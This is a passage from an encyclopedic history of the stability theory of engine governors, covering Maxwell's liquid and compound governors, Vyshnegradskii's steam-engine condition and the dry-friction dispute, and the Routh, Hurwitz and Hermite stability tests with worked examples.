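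Siemens's liquid governor used a revolving cup instead of arms. The cup drew up liquid and threw it over the brim, and this work put a load on the shaft. A screw and a spring connected the cup to the shaft. If the shaft got ahead of the cup, the screw lowered the cup and more liquid flowed over the brim.

This arrangement does not automatically keep the speed constant. Maxwell worked out how the brim and the spring would have to be shaped for it to do so. If the cup turns steadily at a speed s, his equation then reduces to

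(s − ω)(s + ω + 2gρQ/S) = 0,

where ω is the set speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the liquid, Q the rate of overflow and S the strength of the spring. Everything in the second bracket is positive, so s must equal ω whatever the overflow.

Maxwell doubted that anyone could make a brim of exactly the right shape. He predicted that with a plain brim the speed would reach a maximum at a certain driving power, and he thought Siemens's measurements seemed to confirm this. On stability, he said only that the characteristic equation is generally of the fourth degree and that a suitable choice of average overflow reduces it to a cubic. *Notes on a Chronographic Apparatus*, a later discussion of instruments for uniform rotation, describes this governor as excellent in theory but apparently unsatisfactory in practice.

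The paper ends with differential gears, which often connected a machine to its governor. A sudden blow to the machine can jolt the governor through these gears. Maxwell found how to distribute their weight so that the blow moves the valve at once but does not disturb the governor. Similarly, a ball that strikes a cricket bat at the right point does not jar the hands.

### The compound governor

The governor in Maxwell's letter of 1863 had three moving parts. Arms like Thomson's acted on a loose wheel like Jenkin's, and the wheel worked a steam valve or a more powerful brake. Let C be the wheel's moment of inertia and Z its damping, and let T and J be the gains of the two brakes. The characteristic equation is now of the fifth degree,

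n⁵ + pn⁴ + qn³ + rn² + sn + t = 0,

with these coefficients:

- p = X/A + Y/B + Z/C
- q = XY/AB + XZ/AC + YZ/BC + K²/AB
- r = (XYZ + KTC + K²Z)/ABC
- s = KTZ/ABC
- t = KTJ/ABC

Paolo Ruffini and Niels Abel had proved earlier in the century that no general formula gives the roots of such an equation in terms of its coefficients. An engineer needs only the signs of the roots' real parts, but factoring no longer gives those signs in a few lines, as it does for a cubic.

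Maxwell found two conditions that every stable machine of this kind must meet: pq must be greater than r, and ps greater than t. He described them as the stability conditions of the two governors taken separately, and said he could not show that they were enough to guarantee stability.

Maxwell's two conditions do not guarantee stability. Suppose A, B, C and K are all 1 and each of the three dampings is 0.5. The first condition then requires T to be below 2, and the second requires J to be below 0.75. Setting T to 1 and J to 0.5 satisfies both comfortably, but the equation then has a pair of roots at about 0.08 ± 0.65i, so each swing is more than twice the size of the last. With T at 1, the true limit on J is about 0.39. Thomson's governor alone, with the same arms, shaft and brake, would be stable. Connecting another part to a stable machine can therefore make it hunt, even when the settings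 meet both of Maxwell's conditions.

The compound governor had already been built and used, so at least one setting presumably worked, but Maxwell could not say in general which settings would. He wrote that he had not completely determined the stability conditions for equations above the third degree, and hoped that mathematicians would take up the subject. Edward Routh published a complete test nine years later.

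### Watt's governor in the paper

Maxwell described Watt's centrifugal governor in a single sentence and classed it as a moderator. *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science* says that he considered "in particular the well-known centrifugal governor". Accounts like this one can give the mistaken impression that he explained why mill engines hunted.

Maxwell's equation for a moderator cannot produce hunting. It has one root, −F/M, which is negative for any positive gain, so a disturbance dies away without swinging. With M fixed, raising F from 1 to 100 makes the disturbance die away a hundred times as fast. Real engines hunted because of the lag and friction that this equation leaves out.

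Maxwell's general argument extends to mill engines. He wrote that increasing a machine's governing power usually leads at some point to a growing oscillation, and that a complex root is responsible. Engineers could also have applied his equations to a steam engine with the compound governor. But no equation in the paper would have let a mill owner work out whether an ordinary engine would hunt. Åström, following Bennett, notes that Maxwell was concerned with special governors for instruments rather than with the typical engine governor.

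Maxwell's equations for Thomson's governor nearly describe Watt's, but they lack a force that pulls the balls back towards a particular angle for each speed. That force also gives Watt's governor its offset. Adding it produces another cubic equation, whose roots can describe a growing oscillation. Vyshnegradskii analysed a steam engine with this kind of governor in 1876.

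## Vyshnegradskii's steam engine and his design rules

In 1876 the Russian engineer Ivan Vyshnegradskii published a stability analysis of an ordinary steam engine with a flyball governor, something Maxwell's paper had lacked. He directed the Technological Institute in St Petersburg, had designed machinery for gunpowder and cartridge factories, and later became Russia's finance minister. Grigorian's *Vyshnegradsky, Ivan Alekseevich* lists a short French note of 1876 and longer versions in several languages over the next three years.

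Earlier engineers had usually studied the governor on its own. According to the Soviet biographical essay *Иван Алексеевич Вышнеградский* (1948), they assumed that the spindle turned at a fixed speed and calculated where the balls would settle. That method gives the offset, but it cannot reveal hunting, in which the balls change the engine's speed and the speed in turn moves the balls. Vyshnegradskii put the engine and the governor into one set of equations. The Open University's *Classic Papers in Information & Communication Technology* notes that he reached his stability condition without knowing of Maxwell's work.

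### Three equations for an engine

Ball and Holmes use a simplified version of his model from a 1962 textbook by the mathematician Lev Pontryagin. Its three variables are the angle φ between the governor's arms and the spindle, the rate ψ at which that angle changes, and the speed ω of the engine's flywheel:

dφ/dt = ψ

dψ/dt = c²ω² sin φ cos φ − g sin φ − (b/m)ψ

dω/dt = (k cos φ − F)/J.

The first equation only defines ψ. The second describes the balls. Gears turn the spindle c times as fast as the flywheel, which throws the balls outwards, while gravity pulls them back. Each ball has mass m, the arms are one unit long, and b is the friction in the governor for each unit of the arms' speed. The third equation describes the engine. Steam drives it with a turning force of k cos φ, which falls as the balls rise and the valve closes. The load resists with a force F, and the flywheel has a moment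 of inertia J. (In Maxwell's equations F was a gain. Here it is the load.)

The engine runs steadily when the steam exactly matches the load, so cos φ₀ = F/k. The balls must also be in balance at that angle, which requires c²ω₀² = g/cos φ₀ = gk/F. The steady speed ω₀ therefore varies inversely with the square root of the load, and each small extra unit of load lowers it by

ν = ω₀/2F.

Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, call ν the non-uniformity of the engine's performance. The offset in speed after a small change of load is ν times the change. An engine running at 100 revolutions per minute against a load of 50 units has a ν of 1, so one more unit of load slows it by about one revolution per minute.

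Åström uses F for both the load in the stability condition and the non-uniformity in the design rules, which can mislead readers. The two quantities move in opposite directions, because a lighter load means a larger ν.

Linearisation replaces the three variables with small departures from steady running, δφ, δψ and δω:

dδφ/dt = δψ

dδψ/dt = −q δφ − (b/m) δψ + (2g sin φ₀/ω₀) δω

dδω/dt = −(k sin φ₀/J) δφ.

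The constant q stands for g sin²φ₀/cos φ₀. It measures how strongly the balls return to their proper angle when the speed is right, which is the force that Maxwell's equations for Thomson's governor lacked. Substituting e^(nt) as before and eliminating the three departures gives a cubic whose last term is 2gk sin²φ₀/(Jω₀). Since k cos φ₀ equals F, that term is the same as q/(Jν), and the characteristic equation becomes

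n³ + (b/m)n² + qn + q/(Jν) = 0.

Maxwell's test for a cubic requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the last. The constant q then cancels, which leaves

bJν/m > 1.

The condition compares two times. The first, Jν, equals in this model the energy stored in the flywheel, ½Jω₀², divided by the power that the load draws, Fω₀. This is how long the flywheel's energy could drive the load at that power. The second, m/b, is the time in which friction alone would slow the governor's arms to about 37% of their initial speed. The engine is stable if the first time is longer than the second.

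### Four ways to start hunting

Heavier balls, less friction in the governor, a lighter flywheel and a smaller offset each lower bJν/m and so bring the engine closer to hunting. Heavier balls take longer to stop against the same friction. A lighter flywheel lets the engine's speed change more while the balls are still catching up.

Sotomayor and colleagues extended the condition to valves that admit steam by any rule. A smaller offset reduces stability because it requires a higher gain. If a builder doubles the change in steam for each degree the arms move, ν halves and so does bJν/m. An isochronous governor that moves the valve directly has a ν of zero, so in this model it can't be made stable by adding friction or a larger flywheel.

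Suppose an engine has b = 1.5 and m = Jν = q = 1. Its characteristic equation is n³ + 1.5n² + n + 1 = 0, with roots at −1.32 and −0.09 ± 0.87i. If a mechanic then halves the friction by polishing the governor's joints, the real root moves to −0.89 and the complex pair to 0.07 ± 1.06i, so the engine starts to hunt. The table compares this with the other three changes, each made to the original engine. The last column gives each swing as a percentage of the one before.

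| Change | bJν/m | Size of each swing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 52% |
| friction halved | 0.75 | 151% |
| ball mass doubled | 0.75 | 151% |
| flywheel inertia halved | 0.75 | 147% |
| offset halved by a steeper valve | 0.75 | 147% |

The polished engine has exactly the same offset as before, so someone who compared only its settled speeds would find nothing wrong.

A heavier load can bring the engine to the stability limit even if the mechanic changes nothing. In this model ν falls as the load F rises, in proportion to F^(−3/2), so a 31% heavier load lowers the original engine's ν from 1.5 to the limit of 1. A mill engine might run well with some of its looms connected and hunt when the rest start up.

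Below the critical friction, Ball and Holmes's model settles into a lasting oscillation whose amplitude increases as the friction falls. At a still lower friction, that oscillation also becomes unstable, and a second frequency appears in the motion.

### Did better engines hunt more?

Three of the four harmful changes sound like improvements, and the fourth, heavier balls, gives a governor more force to move its valve. This suggests an appealing explanation of the trouble with governors, that builders' improvements to their engines made them hunt. Sotomayor and colleagues report that improvements in design towards the middle of the nineteenth century made operation less reliable. Kuznetsov (2020), in *Теория скрытых колебаний и устойчивость систем управления* ("The theory of hidden oscillations and the stability of control systems"), goes further and writes that such swings made many engines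 of the time unworkable and that the accident rate was high.

Neither work gives the ball mass, flywheel inertia or number of failures for any actual engine. Sotomayor and colleagues rely on three accounts from the twentieth century or later, by Pontryagin, Denny and MacFarlane.

There are good reasons to expect some of these changes. Larger engines needed larger valves, and so governors with more force. Faster engines could use smaller flywheels. At twice the speed and the same power, each stroke delivers half as much energy, so a flywheel that stores half as much smooths the strokes equally well. That halves how long the flywheel could drive the load, and so halves bJν/m.

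Porter's loaded governor of 1858 was an improvement that could reduce stability. Its sliding weight, of mass M, rises as the arms open, so it adds inertia to the balls. With equal arms, the m in Vyshnegradskii's condition becomes m + 2M sin²φ₀. If the weight is eight times as heavy as one ball and the arms are at 30 degrees, this equals 5m, so the governor needs five times as much damping for the same stability margin. That is still better than using plain balls nine times as heavy, which would give the same force at the valve but need nine times the damping.

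Vyshnegradskii's rules explain how a better engine could begin to hunt, but nobody seems to have shown that this was the usual cause. The many patents for removing the offset fit this explanation better than the evidence on friction does. *A Treatise on Working the Steam Engine* describes problems with governors that stuck, not with governors that moved too freely. Reports of hunting also predate the supposed improvements.

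### A map of stable and unstable engines

Vyshnegradskii turned his condition into a diagram that a designer could use without solving a cubic. The characteristic equation has three coefficients, but a change in the unit of time makes the last one equal to 1. With r standing for q/(Jν), and n replaced by z times the cube root of r, the equation becomes

z³ + xz² + yz + 1 = 0,

where x = (b/m)/r^(1/3) and y = q/r^(2/3). Every engine is now a single point on a sheet of paper, with x measured across and y measured upwards. The product xy equals bJν/m, so the curve xy = 1 separates the stable engines from those that hunt.

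A second curve, inside the stable region, marks off the engines that return to their steady speed without oscillating. For those engines, all three roots are real.

| x | y | xy | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | swings grow |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | swings continue for ever |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | swings fade |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | returns without swinging |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | returns without swinging, but more slowly |

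The first row describes the polished engine, and the third describes the original. Changing the friction or ball mass moves the point only horizontally, while doubling the flywheel's inertia raises x by 26% and y by 59%.

A designer gains nothing by moving as far as possible from the unstable region. The three roots multiply to −1, so the slowest part of a disturbance cannot fade faster than e^(−t) in the new unit of time. An engine at x = y = 3 reaches that limit, with all three roots at −1. At x = y = 5, the slowest root is −0.27, and the engine takes nearly four times as long to recover.

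The diagram also leaves out a source of stability. In Vyshnegradskii's model the load is the same at every speed, so an engine without a governor would never settle. Many real loads resist more strongly as the speed rises. If C is the rate at which the engine's speed would return to normal by itself, the condition becomes

xy + x²C + xC² > 1.

With C at 0.5, the left side of the condition is 1.22 for the polished engine instead of 0.75, and the engine stops hunting. *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* likewise finds that this self-regulation enlarges the stable region. Self-regulation does not remove the need for damping in the governor, because every term on the left side contains x.

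### The dispute over dry friction

Vyshnegradskii's original equations included dry friction, but he dropped it to make them linear. That left damping as the governor's only protection against hunting, so he concluded that a governor could not work properly without a "cataract", or oil damper. The 1948 essay describes a fierce dispute over this claim and calls the claim an error that other papers corrected within a few years.

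Dry friction can partly replace a cataract. Its force is constant, so the energy it removes in each swing is proportional to the width of the swing. The energy that damping removes and the energy that the steam adds both grow with the square of the width. Dry friction therefore has a strong effect on small swings and almost none on large ones.

An engine that fails Vyshnegradskii's condition can therefore run steadily for a long time. *Divergence Method* gives an example with x at 1 and y at 0.75, in which dry friction stops small disturbances but not large ones. With y at 0.5, friction cannot stop even small disturbances. The first engine might seem sound until someone disconnected a whole row of looms at once. Vyshnegradskii was wrong to think that such a governor always needed a cataract, but a builder who left it out was relying on disturbances staying small.

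The more serious objection concerned engines that met the condition. Kuznetsov and colleagues recount that Vyshnegradskii conjectured, on engineering grounds, that these engines would settle from any starting point. Dry friction adds to the losses that already shrink every swing, so the energy argument seems to support him, but friction also delays the balls and so increases the lag.

In 1885 the French engineer Léauté showed that governors with dry friction can oscillate indefinitely. The Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky cited this result when he criticised Vyshnegradskii's approach.

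Linearisation could not settle Vyshnegradskii's conjecture, which was about global stability, meaning that disturbances of every size die away. Linearisation tests only whether small disturbances die away, which is local stability. Dry friction also cannot be linearised at any scale, because it jumps from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other when the governor's arms reverse, and the jump stays the same size however small the motion becomes.

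In 1944, nearly seventy years after Vyshnegradskii's original paper, Alexander Andronov and A. G. Maier replied by restoring dry friction to his model and proving that xy > 1 guarantees global stability. From every starting point, the engine settles somewhere in a narrow band of speeds rather than at one exact speed, because friction can hold the governor's balls in position while the other forces on them are slightly out of balance.

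Lasting oscillations like Léauté's must therefore come from settings that violate the condition or from something the model omits. For example, the model omits friction that is stronger when the parts are stuck than when they slide, which can keep an engine oscillating even if its damping is adequate. The proof shows that Vyshnegradskii was right to ignore the dry friction in his equations when xy is above 1, but it does not show that every kind of friction in a real governor is harmless.

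### Governors with a servo motor

When a valve is too heavy for the balls to move directly, they can control a servo motor, a separate engine that supplies the force. Vyshnegradskii published a second paper in 1878 on these indirect governors. A servo motor takes time to respond, so it adds a fourth variable to the three in his model.

With that fourth variable, local stability no longer guarantees global stability. In the three-variable model, an engineer could replace the dry friction with damping of any strength and test whether the resulting linear equation is stable. Extra damping only increases x, so an engine with xy above 1 passes the test for any amount of damping. In 1957 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman proposed that any system that passes such a test for its one non-linear part must be globally stable. Kuznetsov writes that this holds for systems with three variables but not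 for those with four.

One of his counterexamples is Vyshnegradskii's governor with a servo motor. He takes settings that give an xy of 1.56, well above the old limit, and slightly smooths the jump in the dry friction. The model can then keep oscillating even though its steady state is stable. Kuznetsov and Gennady Leonov call such an oscillation hidden because no small disturbance of a steady state leads to it. In a simulation started near the steady speed, the engine will always settle, so to find the oscillation an engineer has to start from one of the larger disturbances that lead to it.

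Kalman wrote to Kuznetsov in 2011 that he had been "far too young and lacking technical mathematical knowledge" to pursue the question further. Kuznetsov also describes damage from hidden oscillations in drilling rigs. A sudden change in friction at the bit can push a steadily turning drill into a lasting twisting oscillation, which sometimes breaks it.

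## Routh's test, Stodola's turbine and Hurwitz's determinants

A governor with a servo motor has a characteristic equation of at least the fourth degree, which neither Maxwell's condition nor Vyshnegradskii's diagram can handle. Edward Routh, a Cambridge mathematics tutor, published a stability test for equations of any degree in 1877. Adolf Hurwitz, a mathematician in Zurich, published an equivalent test in 1895 without knowing of Routh's.

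### The Adams Prize

The Adams Prize was a Cambridge competition for an essay on a set subject. Maxwell won it in 1857 with his essay on Saturn's rings and later became an examiner. The obituary *Edward John Routh* (1907) records that Maxwell, James Challis and George Stokes signed the announcement of the subject for 1875–77, "The Criterion of Dynamical Stability".

Accounts of the prize give different years because they date different events. Bissell calls it the 1875 prize, after the year the examiners set the subject. Åström refers to Routh's paper of 1876, the year Routh wrote nearly all of it. The title page of Routh's *A Treatise on the Stability of a Given State of Motion* dates the award to 1877, and the essay was published as a book that year.

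Routh and Maxwell were students together at Cambridge, where Routh came first and Maxwell second in the mathematics examination of 1854. Routh became the most successful coach the examination ever had. Fuller (2004), in *Routh, Edward John*, counts more than 600 pupils, 27 of whom came first in their year. Routh married the daughter of George Airy, whose telescope drives had oscillated. According to Bissell, Routh had worked on stability for several years before the competition and had already solved the problem for the fifth degree, the degree of the equation for Maxwell's compound governor.

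The lecture slides *Routh–Hurwitz Criterion* describe the essay as the answer to the problem Maxwell posed in 1868. Mathematically it was, but the obituary gives a different reason for the choice of subject and does not mention governors. In the early 1870s physicists hoped to explain some apparently static properties of matter by hidden motion, such as that of spinning flywheels. A motion that dies away cannot explain a permanent property, so they needed to know which motions last. Maxwell had reasons to want the answer both for governors and for explaining matter.

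### Routh's table

Routh's test uses only the coefficients of the characteristic equation. Take

n⁵ + n⁴ + 2n³ + n² + 3n + 1 = 0.

In Maxwell's notation for fifth-degree equations, p = 1, q = 2, r = 1, s = 3 and t = 1. The equation meets both conditions he found, because pq = 2 is greater than r and ps = 3 is greater than t.

The first two rows of the table contain the coefficients, taken alternately. The first row starts with the coefficient of n⁵ and the second with that of n⁴. Each later number comes from the two rows above it:

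1. Multiply the first number of the lower row by the number in the upper row that is one column to the right of the place to be filled.
2. Subtract the first number of the upper row times the number in the lower row that is one column to the right.
3. Divide by the first number of the lower row.

A blank counts as zero.

| Row | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
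| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | |
| 5 | 3 | | |
| 6 | 1 | | |

The third row, for example, starts with (1 × 2 − 1 × 1)/1 = 1 and continues with (1 × 3 − 1 × 1)/1 = 2. The fourth starts with (1 × 1 − 1 × 2)/1 = −1.

The number of sign changes down the first column equals the number of roots with positive real parts. Here the sign changes twice, from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 3, so two components of any disturbance grow. They must form an oscillation, which means the machine hunts, because every term in the equation is positive when n is a positive real number and the sum can't be zero. The equation's roots are about −0.35, −0.83 ± 1.14i and 0.50 ± 1.09i, so each swing is 18 times the size of the last.

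Maxwell's two conditions for the fifth-degree equation go only as far as the third row of the table. For a general equation of that degree, the third row is (pq − r)/p followed by (ps − t)/p, and Maxwell required both numbers to be positive. In the example, the first negative number appears in the fourth row, so the equation meets both of his conditions.

With letters in place of numbers, the table gives limits that a builder can use. When all the inertias and K in Maxwell's compound governor are 1, its dampings are 0.5 and the gain T of its first brake is 1, the coefficients after the leading 1 are 1.5, 1.75, 1.625, 0.5 and J, where J is the gain of the second brake. Every number in the first column is then positive for any positive J except the fifth, which requires

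J² + 0.25J < 0.25.

Solving this gives 0.39 as the limit on J, which Maxwell's two conditions had put too high.

A zero in the first column means the machine is not stable, and it stops the calculation because the next step would divide by it. If a whole row is zero, the row above it can show how fast the machine oscillates at the limit of stability. For Jenkin's governor at the limiting brake gain of 0.75, the equation is n³ + 1.5n² + 0.5n + 0.75 = 0. The first row is (1, 0.5), the second is (1.5, 0.75), and the third is zero. The second row gives 1.5n² + 0.75 = 0, so n = ±0.71i and the steady oscillation has an angular frequency of 0.71.

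### Why counting signs works

Each new row is the remainder from a division. In the example, the first row stands for the odd powers, n⁵ + 2n³ + 3n, and the second for the even powers, n⁴ + n² + 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives n, with a remainder of n³ + 2n, which is the third row. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers uses the same repeated division.

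Now add the second and third rows to get a polynomial of the fourth degree, n⁴ + n³ + n² + 2n + 1. This has exactly as many roots with positive real parts as the original. To see why, multiply it by n + 1, which brings it back to the fifth degree and adds only the harmless root −1. The product is

n⁵ + 2n⁴ + 2n³ + 3n² + 3n + 1,

which is the original polynomial plus n⁴ + 2n².

Suppose we add this extra amount gradually. The roots then move smoothly, and a root can pass from the decaying side to the growing side only through a purely imaginary value, n = iω. At such a value the even powers are real and the odd powers are imaginary, so the sum of each group must equal zero separately. The odd powers add up to iω[(ω² − 1)² + 2], which is zero only if ω is zero. But the whole polynomial equals 1 when n is zero, so no root can cross.

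Each repetition of the step lowers the degree by one and removes one real root, equal to minus the ratio of two neighbouring numbers in the first column, the lower divided by the upper. In the example, the removed roots are −1, −1, 1, 3 and −1/3. The original equation has different roots, but it also has three with negative real parts and two with positive real parts. A removed root is positive exactly where the first column changes sign. The argument works for any polynomial whose first column contains no zeros.

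Routh's own proof was less direct and used a theorem of the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Barkovsky (2008), in *Lectures on the Routh-Hurwitz problem*, explains the idea with a curve. As ω runs through all real values, the polynomial's value at iω traces a path in the complex plane. After a fixed rotation that makes the ends of the path horizontal, the line from zero to the moving point makes half a turn anticlockwise for each decaying root and half a turn clockwise for each growing one. A stable polynomial of the fifth degree therefore makes five half-turns, while the example makes only one. Routh's divisions give the number of half-turns without drawing the curve.

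### A turbine at the end of a pipe

Aurel Stodola, a Slovak engineer, became a professor at the Federal Polytechnic in Zurich in 1892. There he studied how to regulate high-pressure water turbines. Following Vyshnegradskii, he began with a third-degree model, which he could place on Vyshnegradskii's diagram. His more realistic model was of the seventh degree.

The degree of the characteristic equation is the number of quantities needed to describe the machine's state at one moment. The position and speed of the governor's arms are two. The turbine's speed, the position of a servo motor and the flow of water in the supply pipe bring the total to five. An air vessel that cushions the pipe would add its pressure, and a damper mounted on a spring would add its position. Bissell gives the degree of Stodola's model but not its variables, so this list only illustrates how a turbine model can reach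 degree seven.

The water in the pipe makes a turbine harder to regulate than a steam engine. Suppose the governor opens the gate 1% wider. The water is too heavy to speed up at once, so at first the same flow passes through a wider opening, and the pressure at the turbine drops by about 2%. The power drops by the same amount, although opening the gate was meant to raise it. The power rises to 1% above its old value only as the water speeds up.

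A simple modern model shows what this does to stability. Let T_a be the time in which the full turning force would bring the machine from rest to its set speed, and T_w the time in which the full water pressure would bring the water in the pipe to its normal speed. If the governor moves the gate by K% for every 1% of error in the speed, the characteristic equation is

½T_aT_w n² + (T_a − KT_w)n + K = 0.

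The turbine is stable if the gain K is less than T_a/T_w. With T_a at 8 seconds and T_w at 1.5, the limit is 5.3, so the speed must differ by at least about 19% between no load and full load. If an engineer leaves the water out of the model by setting T_w to zero, every positive gain appears safe.

Åström credits Stodola with introducing time constants such as T_a and T_w, and with measuring disturbances as percentages. Both let engineers compare a small turbine with a large one. Time constants also help engineers simplify a model, because they can usually leave out a part that responds in a hundredth of a second when calculating swings that last several seconds. The 1.5 seconds of the water column is too long to ignore.

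Stodola also used an inertia governor, which responds to acceleration as well as speed. According to Åström, this allowed a much higher gain. If the gate in the simple model also moves by D% for every 1% per second of acceleration, the limit on K rises to (T_a + D)/T_w, which is 7.3 when D is 3 seconds. But D must stay below half of T_a, which is 4 seconds here, because above that the coefficient of n² becomes negative and the machine runs away.

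A quick check for polynomials of any degree is usually named after Stodola, and Barkovsky dates it to 1893. If a polynomial is stable, all its coefficients are nonzero and have the same sign, because it is a product of factors of the forms n + a and n² + bn + c in which a, b and c are positive. An engineer can therefore reject some designs at a glance, such as the undamped telescope drive, whose equation n³ + 3.25n + k = 0 has no n² term. Above the second degree, however, an unstable polynomial can also pass the check, as the example in Routh's table does.

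### Hurwitz's determinants

Stodola needed a complete test for his seventh-degree equation, and he put the general problem to Hurwitz, who had joined the Polytechnic in the same year. Bissell writes that Hurwitz "very soon" had an answer. The slides date the answer to 1893, and Hurwitz published his proof in 1895.

Stodola published Hurwitz's criterion for engineers in 1894, without a proof, before the proof had reached mathematicians. His study appeared in parts in the *Schweizerische Bauzeitung*, a Swiss engineering weekly. Structurae's *Schweizerische Bauzeitung* (2020) lists an article of his in a November 1893 issue, and further parts followed in 1894.

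The test uses determinants, which are numbers calculated from square arrays. A single number is its own determinant. For an array of two rows, the determinant is the top left number times the bottom right, minus the top right times the bottom left. For a larger array, one multiplies each number in the first row by the determinant of the array left after removing that number's row and column, then alternately adds and subtracts the products.

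Write the polynomial so that its first coefficient is positive. The first row of Hurwitz's array contains the second, fourth and sixth coefficients and so on, and the second row contains the first, third and fifth. Each following pair of rows repeats these two, shifted one place further to the right. For the cubic n³ + pn² + qn + r, the array is

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p | r | 0 |
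| 1 | q | 0 |
| 0 | p | r |

The polynomial is stable exactly when the determinants of the top left blocks of every size are positive. Here the blocks give

p, pq − r and r(pq − r).

They are all positive when p and r are positive and pq exceeds r, which is Maxwell's condition.

For the fifth-degree example, the five determinants are 1, 1, −1, −3 and −3. Dividing each by the one before it gives 1, −1, 3 and 1, the last four numbers in the first column of Routh's table. The same relation holds for any degree, as long as no divisor is zero. The first column begins with the leading coefficient and the first determinant, so it is entirely positive exactly when the determinants are. The Italian mathematician Enrico Bompiani showed in 1911 that the two tests are equivalent.

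Routh's version is easier to calculate by hand. An equation of the seventh degree requires calculating only nine new numbers, because the other three entries repeat the constant term. A determinant with six rows has up to 720 products when multiplied out in full, though many contain a zero. The determinants are more convenient for theory because they express every condition directly in terms of the coefficients, without division.

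Hurwitz could have found Routh's answer in a textbook, Routh's *The Advanced Part of a Treatise on the Dynamics of a System* (1892). It has eighteen numbered articles on stability conditions for machines with many moving parts, and an earlier chapter treats Watt's governor. Fuller writes that Routh's stability work reached a wider audience mainly through this textbook. The book had little chance of bringing that work to German readers before 1895. According to Routh's obituary, the mathematician Felix Klein, who had supervised Hurwitz's doctorate, came across the book about ten years before Routh's death in 1907 and arranged a German translation.

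### Hermite was first

The French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the general problem before Maxwell asked about it. Barkovsky dates Hermite's work to 1856, and Åström gives both 1854 and 1856. Barkovsky considers "Routh–Hurwitz problem" a poor name because Hermite was the first to pose the problem and obtain fundamental results on it.

Hermite turned the polynomial f into a quadratic form, an expression that contains only squares and products of pairs of variables. He started from

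[f(x)f(y) − f(−x)f(−y)]/(x + y).

For the cubic, half of this is px²y² + (pq − r)xy + r(x² + y²) + qr. The coefficients of the powers of x and y supply the quadratic form

pu² + (pq − r)v² + 2ruw + qrw²,

where u, v and w are new variables. Completing the square removes the mixed term and leaves

p(u + rw/p)² + (pq − r)v² + (r/p)(pq − r)w².

The number of squares with negative coefficients equals the number of roots with positive real parts. When p and r are positive, no component of a disturbance grows if pq exceeds r, but two grow if pq is less than r, because two of the coefficients are then negative. Maxwell's condition of 1868 was thus a special case of a theorem published twelve years earlier.

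Åström says that neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew of this solution, and concludes that "it pays to know the literature". The connection was easy to miss because Hermite counted roots with positive imaginary parts rather than positive real parts, and allowed complex coefficients. Someone with a governor's equation would first have had to rotate its roots by a quarter turn. Hermite deserves the credit for solving the mathematical problem, but Routh's table was much easier to apply to a machine.

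### What the test needs

A builder who applies the test has to trust the linear model and know its coefficients accurately. Suppose Jenkin's governor has a measured brake gain G of 0.6 and a damping Y of 0.5, with the other constants at 1. The limit on G is Y(1 + Y), or 0.75, so the governor seems to have a comfortable margin. If the true gain is 10% higher than measured and the true damping 10% lower, the gain is 0.66 and the limit is 0.65, so the governor hunts even though the calculation was correct.

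In 1978 the Russian mathematician Vladimir Kharitonov found a way to test stability when the coefficients are uncertain. If each coefficient can lie anywhere within a known range, only four polynomials, built from the ends of the ranges, have to be tested. If all four are stable, so is every other polynomial with coefficients in those ranges. The test can fail a real machine that is stable, because it includes combinations of coefficients that the machine can't have. A change in Jenkin's damping, for instance, alters two coefficients together, but the test also covers combinations that no value of the damping could produce.

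The test also shows only whether a machine is stable, and a stable machine may still take an hour to settle. To find how fast a disturbance fades, an engineer can replace n with m − a and test the new polynomial in m. If it passes, every part of the disturbance fades faster than e^(−at). With its brake gain at 0.2 and the same damping, Jenkin's governor passes for a = 0.1 and fails for a = 0.2. The slowest part of the disturbance therefore fades at a rate between 0.1 and 0.2, which agrees with the roots at −0.14 ± 0.38i.

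Loops that make corrections at regular steps need a different substitution. Their disturbances die away if every root z has a size below 1, and z = (1 + n)/(1 − n) turns this into the condition that every n has a negative real part. For the governor with a lag of one step, z² − z + k = 0 becomes

(2 + k)n² + 2(1 − k)n + k = 0.

All three coefficients are positive when k lies between 0 and 1, the same limit as before. A fixed delay in a continuously acting loop is harder to test. A delay of τ puts a factor of e^(−nτ) into the characteristic equation, which is then not a polynomial and usually has infinitely many roots. The test applies only to a polynomial approximation of it.

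At high degrees, tiny errors in the coefficients can move the roots a long way. Åström's example is the equation n²⁰ = 0, whose twenty roots are all zero. If the zero on the right becomes 10⁻¹⁰, the roots move to a circle of radius 0.32. The same can happen to stable equations. The table below uses the polynomials (n + 1)^m, which have degree m and every root at −1. It shows how far one of the middle coefficients can fall before a pair of roots reaches the limit of stability.

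| Degree | Middle coefficient | Fall that ends stability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 89% |
| 7 | 35 | 32% |
| 20 | 184,756 | 0.55% |

Few engineers could have measured a turbine's masses and friction to within half a percent. Even with exact measurements, rounding while multiplying out the polynomial can have the same effect if the degree is high enough. Computer programs therefore usually calculate the roots directly from the equations of motion, without writing out the characteristic equation.

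Barkovsky says that direct calculation with Hurwitz's theorem is usually practical only for equations of the third, fourth or fifth degree. For these, the test is still useful even when the roots can be computed for one machine at one setting, because it gives a condition in symbols, such as K < T_a/T_w, that covers every machine of the same design and shows which part to change.

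## Who used the theory, from 1868 to the telephone amplifier

By 1895 an engineer could test any governor's characteristic equation for stability, but few did. Åström reports the historian Stuart Bennett's judgement that for many years the stability conditions were known only to a scientific circle that included Maxwell, Thomson, Airy and Siemens, and not to ordinary engineers.

Cambridge was a partial exception. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*, lecturers there seem to have taught the stability of governors from Maxwell's time onwards, first to mathematicians and later to engineers. An 1897 engineering examination on heat engines and the dynamics of machines included a question on it. Some young engineers therefore encountered the theory before 1900, but they were a small part of the profession.

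### From Stodola to the textbooks

Åström writes that Maxwell had little effect on practice and Stodola had more, and concludes that researchers should think about how they present results to the people who will use them. Maxwell wrote for the Royal Society and printed no drawings of his governors, while Stodola wrote in an engineering weekly about the kind of turbines his readers were building. Hurwitz reported in 1895 that the results had been applied with great success at a turbine plant in Davos, Switzerland.

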